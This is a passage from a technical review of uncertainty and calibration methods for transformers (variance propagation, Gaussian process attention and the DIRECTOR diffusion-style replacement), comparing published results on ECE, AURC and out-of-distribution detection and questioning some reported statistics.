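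The same factor, which Li and colleagues fit on labelled validation data, accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. In Wieczorek and colleagues' ablation, Streamlining had an average ECE of 5.2% without the factor and 2.8% with it. The mean network had an average ECE of 5.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 3.0%. On these models, Streamlining calibrated about as well as temperature scaling but took at least twice as long.

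Li and colleagues' own results look better. They fine-tuned ViT-Base for CIFAR-100 and applied the method to the attention layers of the last two blocks. With a Laplace posterior, their method had an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 11.4% for averaging 50 samples. With IVON, the figures were 2.3% and 4.7%. But they describe the fitted factor only for their own method, so the comparison favours it. They also took a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers. Its predictions were clearly more uncertain on these than on CIFAR-10 images, where it was slightly underconfident.

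The method worked much less well for GPT-2, where Li and colleagues applied it to the MLPs of the last four blocks and tested it on yes-or-no questions about text. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the ECE was only 2.4%, but accuracy was 50.0%. The NLL was 0.694, almost exactly what a model gets by always answering 0.5, so this is another case of a low ECE from a useless model. On MRPC, which tests paraphrase recognition, accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 66.5% for sampling. The method had a better NLL than sampling on only one of the three tasks, although Li and colleagues say that it systematically outperforms sampling on them.

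### Calibrated Variance Propagation

Wieczorek and colleagues' method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), keeps Streamlining's rules for attention and skip connections. It replaces linearization with exact moments for the activation functions and with the expected value of s² for layer normalization. With these rules, the variances change the mean features at every block.

In the normalization example, uncertainty shrinks the normalized features to 0.76 of their size, which shrinks the queries and keys by the same factor (ignoring any biases). Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so they fall to 0.57 of their size. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 then give attention weights of 0.67, 0.21 and 0.12 instead of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A token with uncertain features therefore spreads its attention more evenly. A normalization layer just before the output similarly shrinks the final scores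 and lowers confidence, as the entropy neurons in GPT-2 do. The size of the correction depends on the variance, which differs between inputs.

This also makes variance errors more harmful. In Streamlining, they affect only the output, but in CVP they distort the features that every later block uses. CVP therefore multiplies the variances by a learned factor just before each activation function and normalization layer. Wieczorek and colleagues fit these factors by minimising the NLL on held-out data, with all other parameters frozen.

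Using a separate factor for each place in the network can correct errors that a single factor at the output can't. For example, assuming independence might make the variance four times too small after attention in one block and two times too large after a skip connection in another. Factors of 4 and 0.5 would correct these errors. But if two features in the same layer have errors in opposite directions, no factor shared by both can correct them. The fitted corrections can also be large. The factor for the final scores was above 100 for BEiT-3 on NLVR2 and below 0.1 for the same type of model on VQAv2. The final variances are therefore partly a result of fitting, and don't directly measure uncertainty about the weights.

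### Results

The table gives results for BEiT-3 on NLVR2, the test with pairs of images, in per cent with standard errors over five training runs.

| Method | Coverage at 0.5% risk | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 8.5 ± 2.7 | 5.61 ± 0.13 | 5.92 ± 0.68 |
| With temperature scaling | 8.5 ± 2.7 | 5.61 ± 0.13 | 1.21 ± 0.04 |
| Streamlining | 8.2 ± 2.2 | 5.66 ± 0.14 | 1.38 ± 0.11 |
| 4 samples | 14.0 ± 2.6 | 5.55 ± 0.14 | 3.93 ± 0.57 |
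| CVP | 14.6 ± 2.6 | 5.24 ± 0.10 | 1.27 ± 0.19 |

CVP kept about 70% more questions than temperature scaling, with almost the same ECE. But if the errors of the two methods are independent, the 6.1-point difference in coverage has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Both methods use the same trained models, so a comparison within each run might be more precise, but Wieczorek and colleagues report only a separate standard error for each method. The difference between CVP and four samples is far too small to be meaningful.

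Coverage at such a low risk varies a lot because it depends on very few mistakes. If a test has 7,000 questions and the model answers 10% of them, the limit allows three errors. One more mistake near the top of the confidence ranking can then reduce the number of questions answered by hundreds.

The results are clearer across all six tests. This table compares CVP with temperature scaling, again in per cent.

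| Model and data | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CVP | AURC, temperature scaling | AURC, CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.34 ± 0.02 | 1.40 ± 0.05 | 6.28 ± 0.01 | 6.18 ± 0.00 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 2.80 ± 0.05 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 2.46 ± 0.02 | 2.16 ± 0.03 |
| Small ViT, CIFAR-10 | 1.11 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.04 | 5.52 ± 0.03 |
| BEiT-3, VQAv2 | 3.74 ± 0.11 | 3.17 ± 0.08 | 7.67 ± 0.02 | 7.57 ± 0.03 |
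| BEiT-3, NLVR2 | 1.21 ± 0.04 | 1.27 ± 0.19 | 5.61 ± 0.13 | 5.24 ± 0.10 |
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 7.68 ± 0.29 | 3.69 ± 0.13 | 10.53 ± 0.03 | 10.30 ± 0.06 |

CVP improved AURC in every test, by 1% to 12% of the original value. It also beat four samples on AURC every time. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, which rose from 87.2% to 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.4% to 83.8% on NLVR2. Wieczorek and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would help show how much comes from better ranking.

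The gain is largest among the most confident answers. Average coverage at 0.5% risk was 14.9% with temperature scaling, 18.6% with four samples and 19.8% with CVP, each with a standard error of 0.5 or 0.6. A clinic that accepts only very reliable answers would benefit more than one would expect from the AURC.

The benefit for calibration is less consistent. CVP had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in four of the six tests, and its average ECE was 2.06%, compared with 2.98% for temperature scaling. Nearly three-quarters of that difference came from ViLT, where temperature scaling had almost no effect. Four samples gave a much lower ECE than CVP on both VQAv2 models (about 2.1% each). On NLVR2 and ImageNet, temperature scaling was at least as good as CVP. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities but not a better ranking should therefore try temperature scaling first.

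CVP took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one sampled pass, so it was faster than four samples but no faster than two. It was more accurate than two samples and ranked answers better in every test.

### What each part contributes

Wieczorek and colleagues also removed parts of CVP one at a time. The table gives averages over the six tests in per cent.

| Version | Coverage at 0.5% risk | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
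| Full CVP | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 6.20 ± 0.02 | 2.19 ± 0.04 |
| Linearized normalization | 16.3 ± 0.4 | 6.34 ± 0.02 | 2.06 ± 0.04 |
| Linearized activation functions | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 6.29 ± 0.02 | 3.52 ± 0.09 |
| One factor, at the output | 16.6 ± 0.5 | 6.48 ± 0.03 | 2.24 ± 0.05 |
| No factors | 17.2 ± 0.6 | 6.46 ± 0.03 | 4.06 ± 0.11 |
| Streamlining | 15.4 ± 0.5 | 6.39 ± 0.02 | 2.83 ± 0.06 |
| Streamlining with factors in every layer | 15.6 ± 0.5 | 6.35 ± 0.02 | 2.87 ± 0.06 |

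(The figures for full CVP differ slightly from the averages above, which suggests that gaps of that size aren't meaningful.)

The factors inside the stack matter most for AURC. Without them, CVP was worse than Streamlining, even though CVP's rules for single layers are more accurate. This is probably because dropping the correlations makes the variances wrong, and the more accurate rules then let those variances distort the features. Streamlining's variances never reach the features, which is also why adding factors to every layer of Streamlining changed little.

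This may also explain an earlier result that seems to favour linearization. Li and colleagues tested small networks without attention, comparing linearization with moment matching, which lets the variances change the means. On the MNIST digits, the ECE was 2.7% with linearization and 49.8% with moment matching, which also lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 94.9%. The weight variances came from a simple Laplace approximation and may have been too large. If so, moment matching would have carried that error into the features at every layer, with no factors to correct it.

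The normalization rule improved ranking but not calibration, since the version with linearized normalization had a slightly lower ECE than full CVP. Treating activation functions exactly improved both ranking and calibration. No single rule accounts for the improvement, so the case for CVP depends on using the rules together.

### Limits

CVP still leaves out part of the uncertainty in attention, because the variances of the query and key weights have no effect on the output. Uncertainty in the features can flatten the attention weights through normalization, but the method doesn't represent uncertainty about which of two very different tokens a token attends to. In the earlier example with values of 1 and −1, that uncertainty accounted for all of the variance.

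CVP also drops the correlations between features and between tokens. Wieczorek and colleagues suggest keeping some in compressed form, which could reduce the need for fitted factors. Even without correlations, CVP roughly doubles the memory needed for a forward pass.

The method also needs a distribution over the weights, and Wieczorek and colleagues tested it only on models trained or fine-tuned with IVON. A Laplace approximation could supply the weight variances after ordinary training, as it did for a few layers in Li and colleagues' tests. Adapting CVP to use it would take more engineering.

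The CVP tests also don't cover unfamiliar inputs, where the case for passing on uncertainty is strongest. All six test sets resemble the data used for training and fitting the factors. The factors might transfer poorly to a new hospital or a new type of image, as a fitted temperature can. Wieczorek and colleagues leave detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work.

Neither method has been tested on text generation. Li and colleagues used GPT-2 only as a classifier, and Wieczorek and colleagues tested only models that choose from a fixed set of answers. A model that writes text feeds each chosen token back in as input, so a propagation method would also need a way to carry uncertainty from one token to the next.

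## Treating attention as a Gaussian process

Gaussian process attention treats an attention layer's output as the value of an unknown function, with the keys and values as evidence about that function. A Gaussian process then gives both the output and its variance. Unlike variance propagation, this method does not need a distribution over the weights.

### Predicting with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It has a mean function, usually zero, and a kernel κ(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A covariance doesn't depend on the order of its two arguments, so the kernel has to be symmetric. A common choice is

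κ(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2)

Under this kernel, the function has similar values at nearby inputs and almost unrelated values at distant ones.

Suppose someone observes the value v at a single input k, and the kernel between k and a new input x is r. The value at x then has

mean = r·v

variance = 1 − r²

If r is 0.9, the mean is 0.9v and the variance is 0.19. If r is 0.1, the mean is 0.1v and the variance is 0.99, almost the same as before the observation.

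With several observations y at inputs X, each with noise of variance σ², the formulas for new inputs X\* are

mean = K\*ₓ (Kₓₓ + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K\*\* − K\*ₓ (Kₓₓ + σ²I)⁻¹ Kₓ\*

Each K is a matrix of kernel values between the sets of inputs in its subscript, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse prevents information shared by several observations from being counted more than once. Suppose a new input has a kernel value of 0.6 with each of two inputs observed without noise. If the two observed inputs are unrelated to each other, the variance falls to 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. If they are the same point, the second observation adds no information, and the variance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

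The observed values y do not appear in the covariance. If the two unrelated observations are both 1, the mean is 1.2, and if they are 1 and −1, the mean is 0. The variance is 0.28 either way.

### Attention as a posterior mean

Standard attention multiplies the values V by a matrix of softmax weights. Kernel attention replaces those weights with kernel values between queries and keys:

F = K_qk V

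This has the same form as the Gaussian process mean, with the queries as the new inputs and the keys as the observed ones. Each column of V takes the place of (Kₓₓ + σ²I)⁻¹y, so each output dimension has its own process. The entries of V therefore equal the observations only in simple cases, such as a single noise-free key. Once the layer has this form, the covariance formula gives a variance for its output.

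Attention corresponds to a Gaussian process only if a kernel replaces softmax. Softmax weights sum to one, so a token with only one key gives it a weight of 1 and outputs v, however poor the match. Kernel attention with r = 0.1 outputs 0.1v instead. To turn an ordinary pre-trained transformer into a set of Gaussian processes, a developer therefore has to change its attention layers and train the model with them.

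### What the variance measures

The keys in self-attention come from the same image or sentence as the query. A high variance therefore means that a token is unlike the other tokens in its input, which is different from uncertainty about the answer. In a photograph of a bird against a clear sky, the patch with the bird is unlike all the others, but the bird may be easy to recognise. In a close-up of a material that never appeared in the training data, every patch may resemble its neighbours, so the variance could be low even though the network has no basis for its answer.

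The variance also does not reflect how much the values differ. A token that attends equally to values of 1 and −1 gets the same variance as one that attends equally to two values of 1, although the choice between the values matters only in the first case.

Training can still make the variance useful. The kernel compares learned projections of the tokens, and training could arrange these so that tokens in difficult images lie far apart. The formula does not guarantee this, so only tests can show whether it happens.

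### Sparse Gaussian process attention

Chen and Li's sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA, 2023) applies this idea to every head in a transformer. It builds on a standard approximation that summarises the data with a small number of inducing points. The method learns a Gaussian distribution, with mean m and covariance S, over the function's values at those points. With one inducing point, the variance at a new input is

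1 − r² + r²S

where S is now a single number. Even a token exactly at the inducing point (r = 1) keeps a variance of S. If S is 0.5, the variance is 0.60 at r = 0.9 and almost 1 at r = 0.1.

SGPA uses the keys as inducing points. Dao and colleagues give its formulas for output dimension i as

μᵢ = K_qk Vᵢ

Σᵢ = K_qq + K_qk (K_kk⁻¹ Sᵢ K_kk⁻¹ − K_kk⁻¹) K_kq

The layer's output is a random draw from a Gaussian with this mean and covariance.

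Because the kernel must be symmetric, SGPA uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys. In the earlier example about a man playing guitar, "performing" would have to attend to "guitar" exactly as strongly as "guitar" attends to "performing", which standard attention does not require.

The shared matrix has a second consequence. Every token's query is identical to its own key, so K_qq, K_qk and K_kk are the same matrix. The formula for the covariance then simplifies to

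Σᵢ = K + Sᵢ − K = Sᵢ

The distance between tokens drops out, and the variance is whatever training has put into S.

An implementation with fewer inducing points than tokens avoids this. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024) say in *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* that SGPA's computing time grows with the square of the number of tokens, N. Inverting an N × N matrix takes time proportional to N³, so a version that runs in N² time must use fewer inducing points than tokens. If the model learns these points in training and uses the same ones for every input, the variance measures how far a token is from places that mattered in training. That comes closer to measuring unfamiliarity than distance from the keys of the same image does.

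SGPA uses variational training, as IVON does, but for function values instead of weights. It maximises

E_q[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

where f stands for the function values that the layer outputs and u for those at the inducing points. For one inducing value with a prior variance of 1 and a mean of 0, reducing S from 1 to 0.01 increases the penalty for distance from the prior by 1.8. The size of S is therefore a compromise between training loss and the prior. The objective doesn't compare the variance with the error rate on new inputs.

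Chen and Li tested SGPA on text, images and graphs. They report competitive accuracy, better calibration on familiar data, and better robustness to unfamiliar data and detection of it. Their calibration figures are not directly comparable with most of those in other papers. chenw20 notes in *Sparse Gaussian Process Attention*, the method's code page, that the published ECE covers the predicted probabilities of all classes, not just the top one.

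Averaging over all classes can make the error look much smaller. Suppose a ten-class model always has a confidence of 0.95 and is right 85% of the time, so its usual ECE is 0.10. The other nine classes share the remaining probability of 0.05, but one of them is correct 15% of the time, so the average gap per class is about 0.011. The all-class ECE is then 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.02, a fifth of the usual value.

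### Restoring asymmetry

Chen, Tao and colleagues' method, KEP-SVGP (KEP for short), keeps separate query and key matrices. It uses the fact that any matrix K, symmetric or not, produces two symmetric ones, KKᵀ and KᵀK. Suppose the first of two tokens gives weights of 0.1 to itself and 0.9 to the second, and the second gives 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to itself. Then

K = [0.1, 0.9; 0.2, 0.8]

KKᵀ = [0.82, 0.74; 0.74, 0.68]

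KᵀK = [0.05, 0.25; 0.25, 1.45]

where semicolons separate the rows. KKᵀ compares tokens by what they attend to, and KᵀK compares them by which tokens attend to them. KEP puts a Gaussian process on each. It then either adds the outputs of the two processes or concatenates them, and a learned linear map brings the result to the required size.

The method also saves computation by using a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by importance. In the example, the squared singular values are 1.493 and 0.007, so the first direction accounts for over 99% of their total. KEP keeps only the top s directions. An extra term in the training loss pushes its learned projections toward these directions, so the model doesn't have to compute the full attention matrix. The matrix it inverts is diagonal, so the inversion takes about s operations instead of s³, and the total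 time grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

For the first process, the output has

mean = EΛ⁻¹m

covariance = EΛ⁻²SEᵀ

where E contains the tokens' projections onto the top directions, Λ contains the singular values, and m and S are again learned. The second process has the same form with its own projections.

This covariance is an approximation that leaves out the part of the kernel outside the top s directions. In the formula for one inducing point, the equivalent step would drop 1 − r² and keep only r²S. If S is 0.5, the variance would be 0.41 at r = 0.9 but 0.005 at r = 0.1, so the token that the inducing point explains least would get the smallest variance. Chen and colleagues justify the approximation because attention matrices are close to low rank, which makes the missing part small overall, and they checked it numerically. But the missing part can still account for most of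 the variance of one unusual token, and a large variance would be most useful for unusual tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested KEP on familiar, shifted and entirely different data. They report good uncertainty estimates without a loss of accuracy.

The correlated Gaussian process transformer, which Bui and colleagues proposed in 2025, has one Gaussian process for the queries and another for the keys, and uses the covariance between the two as the attention weight. The joint covariance matrix of the two processes must still be symmetric, but the part that links queries to keys doesn't have to be.

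For example, let the tokens have positions on a line, and let the key process be a copy of the query process shifted by one unit. With the kernel above, the covariance between the query at 0 and the key at 1 is exp(0) = 1, while the covariance between the query at 1 and the key at 0 is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14. The token at 0 can therefore attend strongly to the token at 1, but not the reverse. The covariance between a token's query and its own key is now only 0.61, so observing only that key would leave a variance of 0.63, whereas in SGPA a token's own key removes all the variance that comes from distance.

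Bui and colleagues also derived a sparse version. Dao and colleagues cite this work but don't use it as a baseline, so their comparison covers only SGPA and KEP.

### Accuracy and calibration in one comparison

Dao and colleagues trained small transformers with standard attention, with KEP in the last block or in every block, and with SGPA. The image models have seven blocks and, with standard attention, 6.24 million parameters. The text models have five blocks and, with standard attention, 3.38 million parameters. The text tasks are judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB) and whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA). Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE, both in per cent and averaged over five runs. For CoLA, the Matthews correlation replaces accuracy, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

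| Data | Standard | KEP, last block | KEP, all blocks | SGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8, 12.5 | 84.5, 10.9 | 82.7, 7.0 | 75.6, 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.9, 30.7 | 55.7, 27.1 | 57.1, 21.3 | 52.8, 10.3 |
| IMDB | 85.6, 7.0 | 85.8, 5.5 | 84.6, 7.8 | 85.4, 6.0 |
| CoLA | 29.9, 26.4 | 30.9, 25.0 | 29.3, 19.0 | 31.5, 26.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the methods that improve calibration most also lose the most accuracy. Calibration improves because confidence falls more than accuracy. If the models are overconfident at every confidence level, their average confidence is their accuracy plus their ECE, which gives about 96% for standard attention, 90% for KEP in all blocks and 78% for SGPA. KEP thus loses about 7 points of confidence and 1 point of accuracy, while SGPA loses 19 points of confidence and 8 of accuracy.

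A user would probably not want SGPA's version of this trade. On CIFAR-10, its NLL is 0.71 and its Brier score is 34.0%, compared with 0.66 and 25.5% for the standard model with temperature scaling. The temperature-scaled model is better on both proper scores, even though its ECE is still 9.2%. Temperature scaling has usually removed much more of the calibration error on CIFAR-10 than it did here, so a better-fitted temperature might widen the gap further.

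KEP in the last block looks more useful. It slightly improves accuracy and ECE on all four data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers AURC from the standard model's 4.1% to 3.5%. KEP in every block raises AURC to 4.5%, so the extra calibration comes with a worse ranking of right and wrong answers. Most differences on the text tasks are too small to be conclusive. For example, the ECE of KEP in every block has a standard error of 3.3 points on IMDB and 5.7 on CoLA.

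The other data sets also show that better calibration does not always lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, KEP in all blocks is both more accurate and better calibrated than standard attention, and SGPA cuts the ECE by two-thirds with almost no change in accuracy. SGPA's low accuracy on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect unstable training, since its standard error of 3.6 points over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs.

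### Tests on unfamiliar images

The Gaussian process variance should be most useful on unfamiliar images. Dao and colleagues tested how well the models separate CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers (SVHN), from CIFAR-100 images and from photographs of scenes (LSUN). The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.1 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
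| KEP, last block | 75.3 | 77.9 | 85.6 |
| KEP, last two blocks | 88.3 | 77.7 | 88.4 |
| KEP, all blocks | 77.2 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| SGPA | 61.6 | 73.4 | 67.3 |

SGPA does worst on all three sets, and KEP in every block is clearly worse than standard attention on LSUN. These results conflict with Chen and Li's report of better detection and support the concern that the variance in these layers doesn't reflect unfamiliarity. However, they test the variance only indirectly, because the scores come from the final class probabilities. SGPA's lower accuracy may also have hurt its detection.

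Some of the numbers are unreliable. The result for KEP in the last block on SVHN has a standard error of 19 points. The rows for standard attention and dropout are identical in every digit, which suggests a copying mistake. But a last-layer Laplace approximation scored between 77% and 91% on the three sets, so the figures for the standard model are plausible.

Gaussian process attention did better on data with milder changes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the NLL was 2.36 with standard attention, 1.85 with KEP in the last block and 1.72 with KEP in all blocks. On CoLA sentences from other sources, the corresponding Brier scores were 65.5%, 62.0% and 55.1%. The standard models are very overconfident even on familiar data, so any method that lowers confidence would probably help. The results don't show that the models recognise which inputs have changed.

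### Why randomness in every block can cost accuracy

Dao and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the use of separate Gaussian processes, which ignore correlations between blocks. For example, if each of seven blocks adds independent noise with a variance of 0.1 to a feature, and the skip connections carry all of it upward, the noise in that feature has a variance of 0.7 at the top. If the blocks' real errors tend to cancel, this is too much noise, and it blurs distinctions the classifier needs.

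Some of the results fit this explanation. When only the last block uses KEP, there is no noise from other attention layers to coordinate with, and accuracy doesn't fall on any data set. Extending KEP to all blocks lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.8 points, many times the standard error. The average scores on IMDB and CoLA also fall, though less conclusively.

This explanation does not account for CIFAR-100, where extending KEP to all blocks raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Noise during training may also reduce overfitting. The standard model has an accuracy of 53% and an average confidence of about 84% on CIFAR-100, so it has more to gain from this than the CIFAR-10 model. The benefit of less overfitting could then outweigh the added disruption on some data sets but not others.

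Separate noise is only one possible cause of SGPA's lower accuracy. The method also replaces softmax and forces queries and keys to match, and either change could lower accuracy without any noise. A more informative experiment would first run each trained model with the noise turned off, then train the same layers with noise that is correlated across blocks. If separate noise is the main cause, the correlated version should recover most of the lost accuracy.

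### Use with large pre-trained models

These comparisons used networks with a few million parameters, trained with the new attention layers in place. Adding Gaussian process attention to an existing model means replacing softmax attention that the other layers already depend on. Converting only the last block would disturb the model least, and it also gave the most consistent results in the small tests.

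Bergna and colleagues' method for frozen networks puts its Gaussian processes on the activation functions, so it does not replace attention. Dao and colleagues train a single model, DIRECTOR, to reproduce the whole sequence of blocks. Their larger experiments use a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and a Qwen-2.5 language model with 494 million.

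## Replacing the stack by one learned random process

Dao and colleagues propose DIRECTOR, which replaces the whole stack of blocks with one small network that runs several times in a row. Each run takes the current features and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next ones, from which the method samples the input to the next run. Dao and colleagues hope to keep the calibration benefit of Gaussian process attention without the loss of accuracy that they attribute to treating each block separately. The latest version of their paper includes the submission checklist for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but that doesn't mean the conference accepted it.

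### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into data, such as images. During training, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little Gaussian noise to an image:

X_t = √(1 − β) · X_{t−1} + √β · ε

Here ε is fresh noise and β sets how much is added. If β is 0.1 at every step, only about 0.5% of the variance still comes from the image after 50 steps. A network then learns to reverse the procedure. Given a noisy image and the step number, it predicts the mean of a Gaussian distribution over the slightly cleaner image. To generate a new image, a user starts with pure noise, draws from the predicted distribution, feeds the result back into the same network and repeats.

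A transformer also changes its input gradually, because each block adds a correction to the features. *From Softmax to Score* (Rosu, Carin and Cheng, 2025) proves that attention updates can exactly match several denoising algorithms. Sakana AI's DiffusionBlocks method uses a similar idea to save memory. It trains each block separately to move the features a little closer to the target, and it performed competitively on five architectures. Both results make it plausible that a stack can work like a diffusion process, though neither concerns calibration.

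DIRECTOR uses only part of the diffusion model. Its path starts at the embedded input instead of noise and ends at the features used for prediction. It learns its steps from an existing transformer, so it has no fixed procedure for adding noise.

### From blocks to random steps

The method first regroups the transformer's operations so that each step ends with attention. In a model with seven blocks, the first step is the first block's attention alone. Each later step is one block's MLP followed by the next block's attention, so the seventh block's MLP is left over after the seventh step. The paper's equations omit this MLP, but it has to become part of the output head to keep the model's computation the same.

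Dao and colleagues number the features backwards, as in a diffusion model, so X_T is the embedded input and X₀ the final features. If every attention layer is a Gaussian process, each step has the distribution

p(X_{t−1} | X_t) = N(μ_t(X_t), Σ_t(X_t))

with a separate mean function μ_t and covariance function Σ_t for each step. DIRECTOR imitates all the steps with

q(X_{t−1} | X_t) = N(m(X_t, t), S(X_t, t))

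where m and S come from one shared network that receives the step number t as an extra input. The network is a single block of a diffusion transformer, in which the scale and shift of layer normalization depend on t, so the same weights can behave differently at each step. For images it has 2.7 million parameters, compared with 6.24 million for the original seven-block model. But that is about three times as many as one original block, so each step has more capacity than the step it replaces.

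To classify an image, the model embeds it and runs the shared network seven times, sampling new features each time. It then passes the last features to the classification head.

### Training by imitation

The original transformer stays frozen during training. The developer runs a labelled example through it and records the features at every step, along with the step's mean and covariance. The shared network receives the recorded features and learns to reproduce the distribution of the next step's features. It also runs through all the steps on its own output, and the cross-entropy of its final answer is a second loss.

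The imitation loss comes from an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the original model's final features:

E[−log q(X₀ | X_T)] ≤ constant + Σₜ E[KL(p(X_{t−1} | X_t) ‖ q(X_{t−1} | X_t))]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the shared network matches a step exactly. For a single feature with mean μ and variance σ², which the network imitates with mean m and variance s², it is

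KL = ½ [σ²/s² − 1 + log(s²/σ²) + (m − μ)²/s²]

An error of 0.1 in the mean adds 0.125 to the loss if both variances are 0.04, but only 0.005 if both are 1. The loss therefore penalises errors most where the original model is most certain.

Dao and colleagues do not train with this formula, because it takes a lot of computation for large covariance matrices. They use a weighted sum of three simpler terms: the squared error of the means, the squared difference between factors of the two covariance matrices, and the label loss. The first term penalizes a given error in the mean equally, whatever the variance.

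The second simplification may also distort the variances. The learned covariance is diagonal, so it keeps no correlations within a step. Suppose two features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The ordinary Cholesky factor of their covariance matrix, a triangular matrix that gives the covariance when multiplied by its transpose, is

L = [1, 0; 0.9, 0.44]

The diagonal matrix closest to L has entries 1 and 0.44, which correspond to variances of 1 and 0.19. Minimizing the exact KL loss would have given variances of 1 and 1. Dao and colleagues use a "Cholesky-like" factor, so the numbers would differ in practice, but matching a diagonal matrix to a factor with off-diagonal entries does not generally match the variances.

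### What an ordinary transformer supplies

Each step of a standard vision transformer gives a single value, so there are no variances for the learned process to imitate. The exact loss cannot be used because the KL divergence from a single point to a Gaussian is infinite. For standard transformers, Dao and colleagues therefore give the covariance term zero weight and train with weights of 0.8 on the means and 0.2 on the labels.

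No uncertainty passes from the original model to DIRECTOR in this version. The mean loss doesn't depend on the learned variances, so only the label loss can train them, and that loss tends to shrink noise. Dao and colleagues don't report how large the variances are after training. In one small test, a fuller covariance matrix reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 81.6%, which suggests the noise can affect accuracy even when it has no target to match.

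The DIRECTOR paper also doesn't specify how many paths the model averages at test time. DIRECTOR took only 27% longer than the standard transformer on CIFAR-10, so it probably drew one path per image. If so, its confidence comes from a single set of final features, and disagreement between possible paths doesn't lower it.

### Results on small models

The main experiments use the small seven-block image models and five-block text models described earlier. Dao and colleagues call the original models pre-trained, but they trained them from scratch on the same small data sets they later used for DIRECTOR. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 45,000 training images, IMDB has 20,000 reviews and CoLA has only 6,355 sentences. The table shows the ECE in per cent before and after replacing the stack, averaged over five runs.

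| Data | Standard | KEP, last block | KEP, all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.5 → 9.7 | 10.9 → 8.6 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7 → 22.3 | 27.1 → 21.2 | 21.3 → 21.4 |
| IMDB | 7.0 → 5.4 | 5.5 → 3.2 | 7.8 → 2.3 |
| CoLA | 26.4 → 23.9 | 25.0 → 13.8 | 19.0 → 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by about two points on CIFAR-10 and three to five on CIFAR-100. AURC also improved in every case, falling from 4.1% to 3.1% for the standard model on CIFAR-10. DIRECTOR therefore avoids the trade-off between calibration and accuracy that Gaussian process attention showed on CIFAR-10.

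The result for KEP in all blocks on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because the paper reports two versions of it. In one, DIRECTOR has 84.7% accuracy and the 5.2% ECE shown above. In the other, it has 87.1% accuracy and an ECE of 8.4%, which is worse than the original model's 7.0%.

The ± figures are labelled standard errors in the main text but standard deviations in some tables. The reported p-value of 0.009 for the standard model's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 is possible only if the figures are standard deviations, so the averages are more precise than the main text implies.

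Dao and colleagues also made 40 runs on CoLA. In these, KEP in the last block improved the result by 5 points (from 22.5% to 17.5%) instead of 11, and the Matthews correlation fell slightly instead of rising. For the standard transformer, all seven averages over 40 runs equal those over five runs, and the standard deviations are what you would get by counting each of the five runs eight times. The researchers may have trained eight copies of DIRECTOR from each of five transformers. If so, treating the 40 pairs as independent makes the p-values for comparing the two models too small.

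### Comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs no new network. The next table compares it with DIRECTOR when both start from the standard transformer. ECE and AURC are in per cent.

| Data | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, DIRECTOR | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, DIRECTOR | AURC, temperature scaling | AURC, DIRECTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
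| CIFAR-100 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 22.3 | 18.6 |
| IMDB | 2.9 | 5.4 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| CoLA | 23.2 | 23.9 | 1.10 | 1.43 | 20.8 | 19.7 |

Temperature scaling has a lower ECE and NLL than DIRECTOR on all four data sets, although the ECE differences on CIFAR-10 and CoLA are small. DIRECTOR has a better AURC, partly because it is more accurate.

Dao and colleagues instead compare temperature scaling with versions of DIRECTOR that start from KEP, using the best settings for each data set. Temperature scaling still has a lower ECE on CIFAR-100 (17.1% against 21.4%) and a slightly lower ECE on IMDB (2.9% against 3.2%, well within the variation between runs). DIRECTOR has a much lower ECE on CoLA (12.9% against 23.2%), but the KEP model it started from was already at 19.0%, so part of that difference comes from KEP.

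The two methods also work together. With a temperature fitted to each model on CIFAR-10, DIRECTOR had an ECE of 5.7%, compared with 9.2% for the standard transformer. Dao and colleagues conclude that the lack of a fitted temperature can't explain DIRECTOR's gains.

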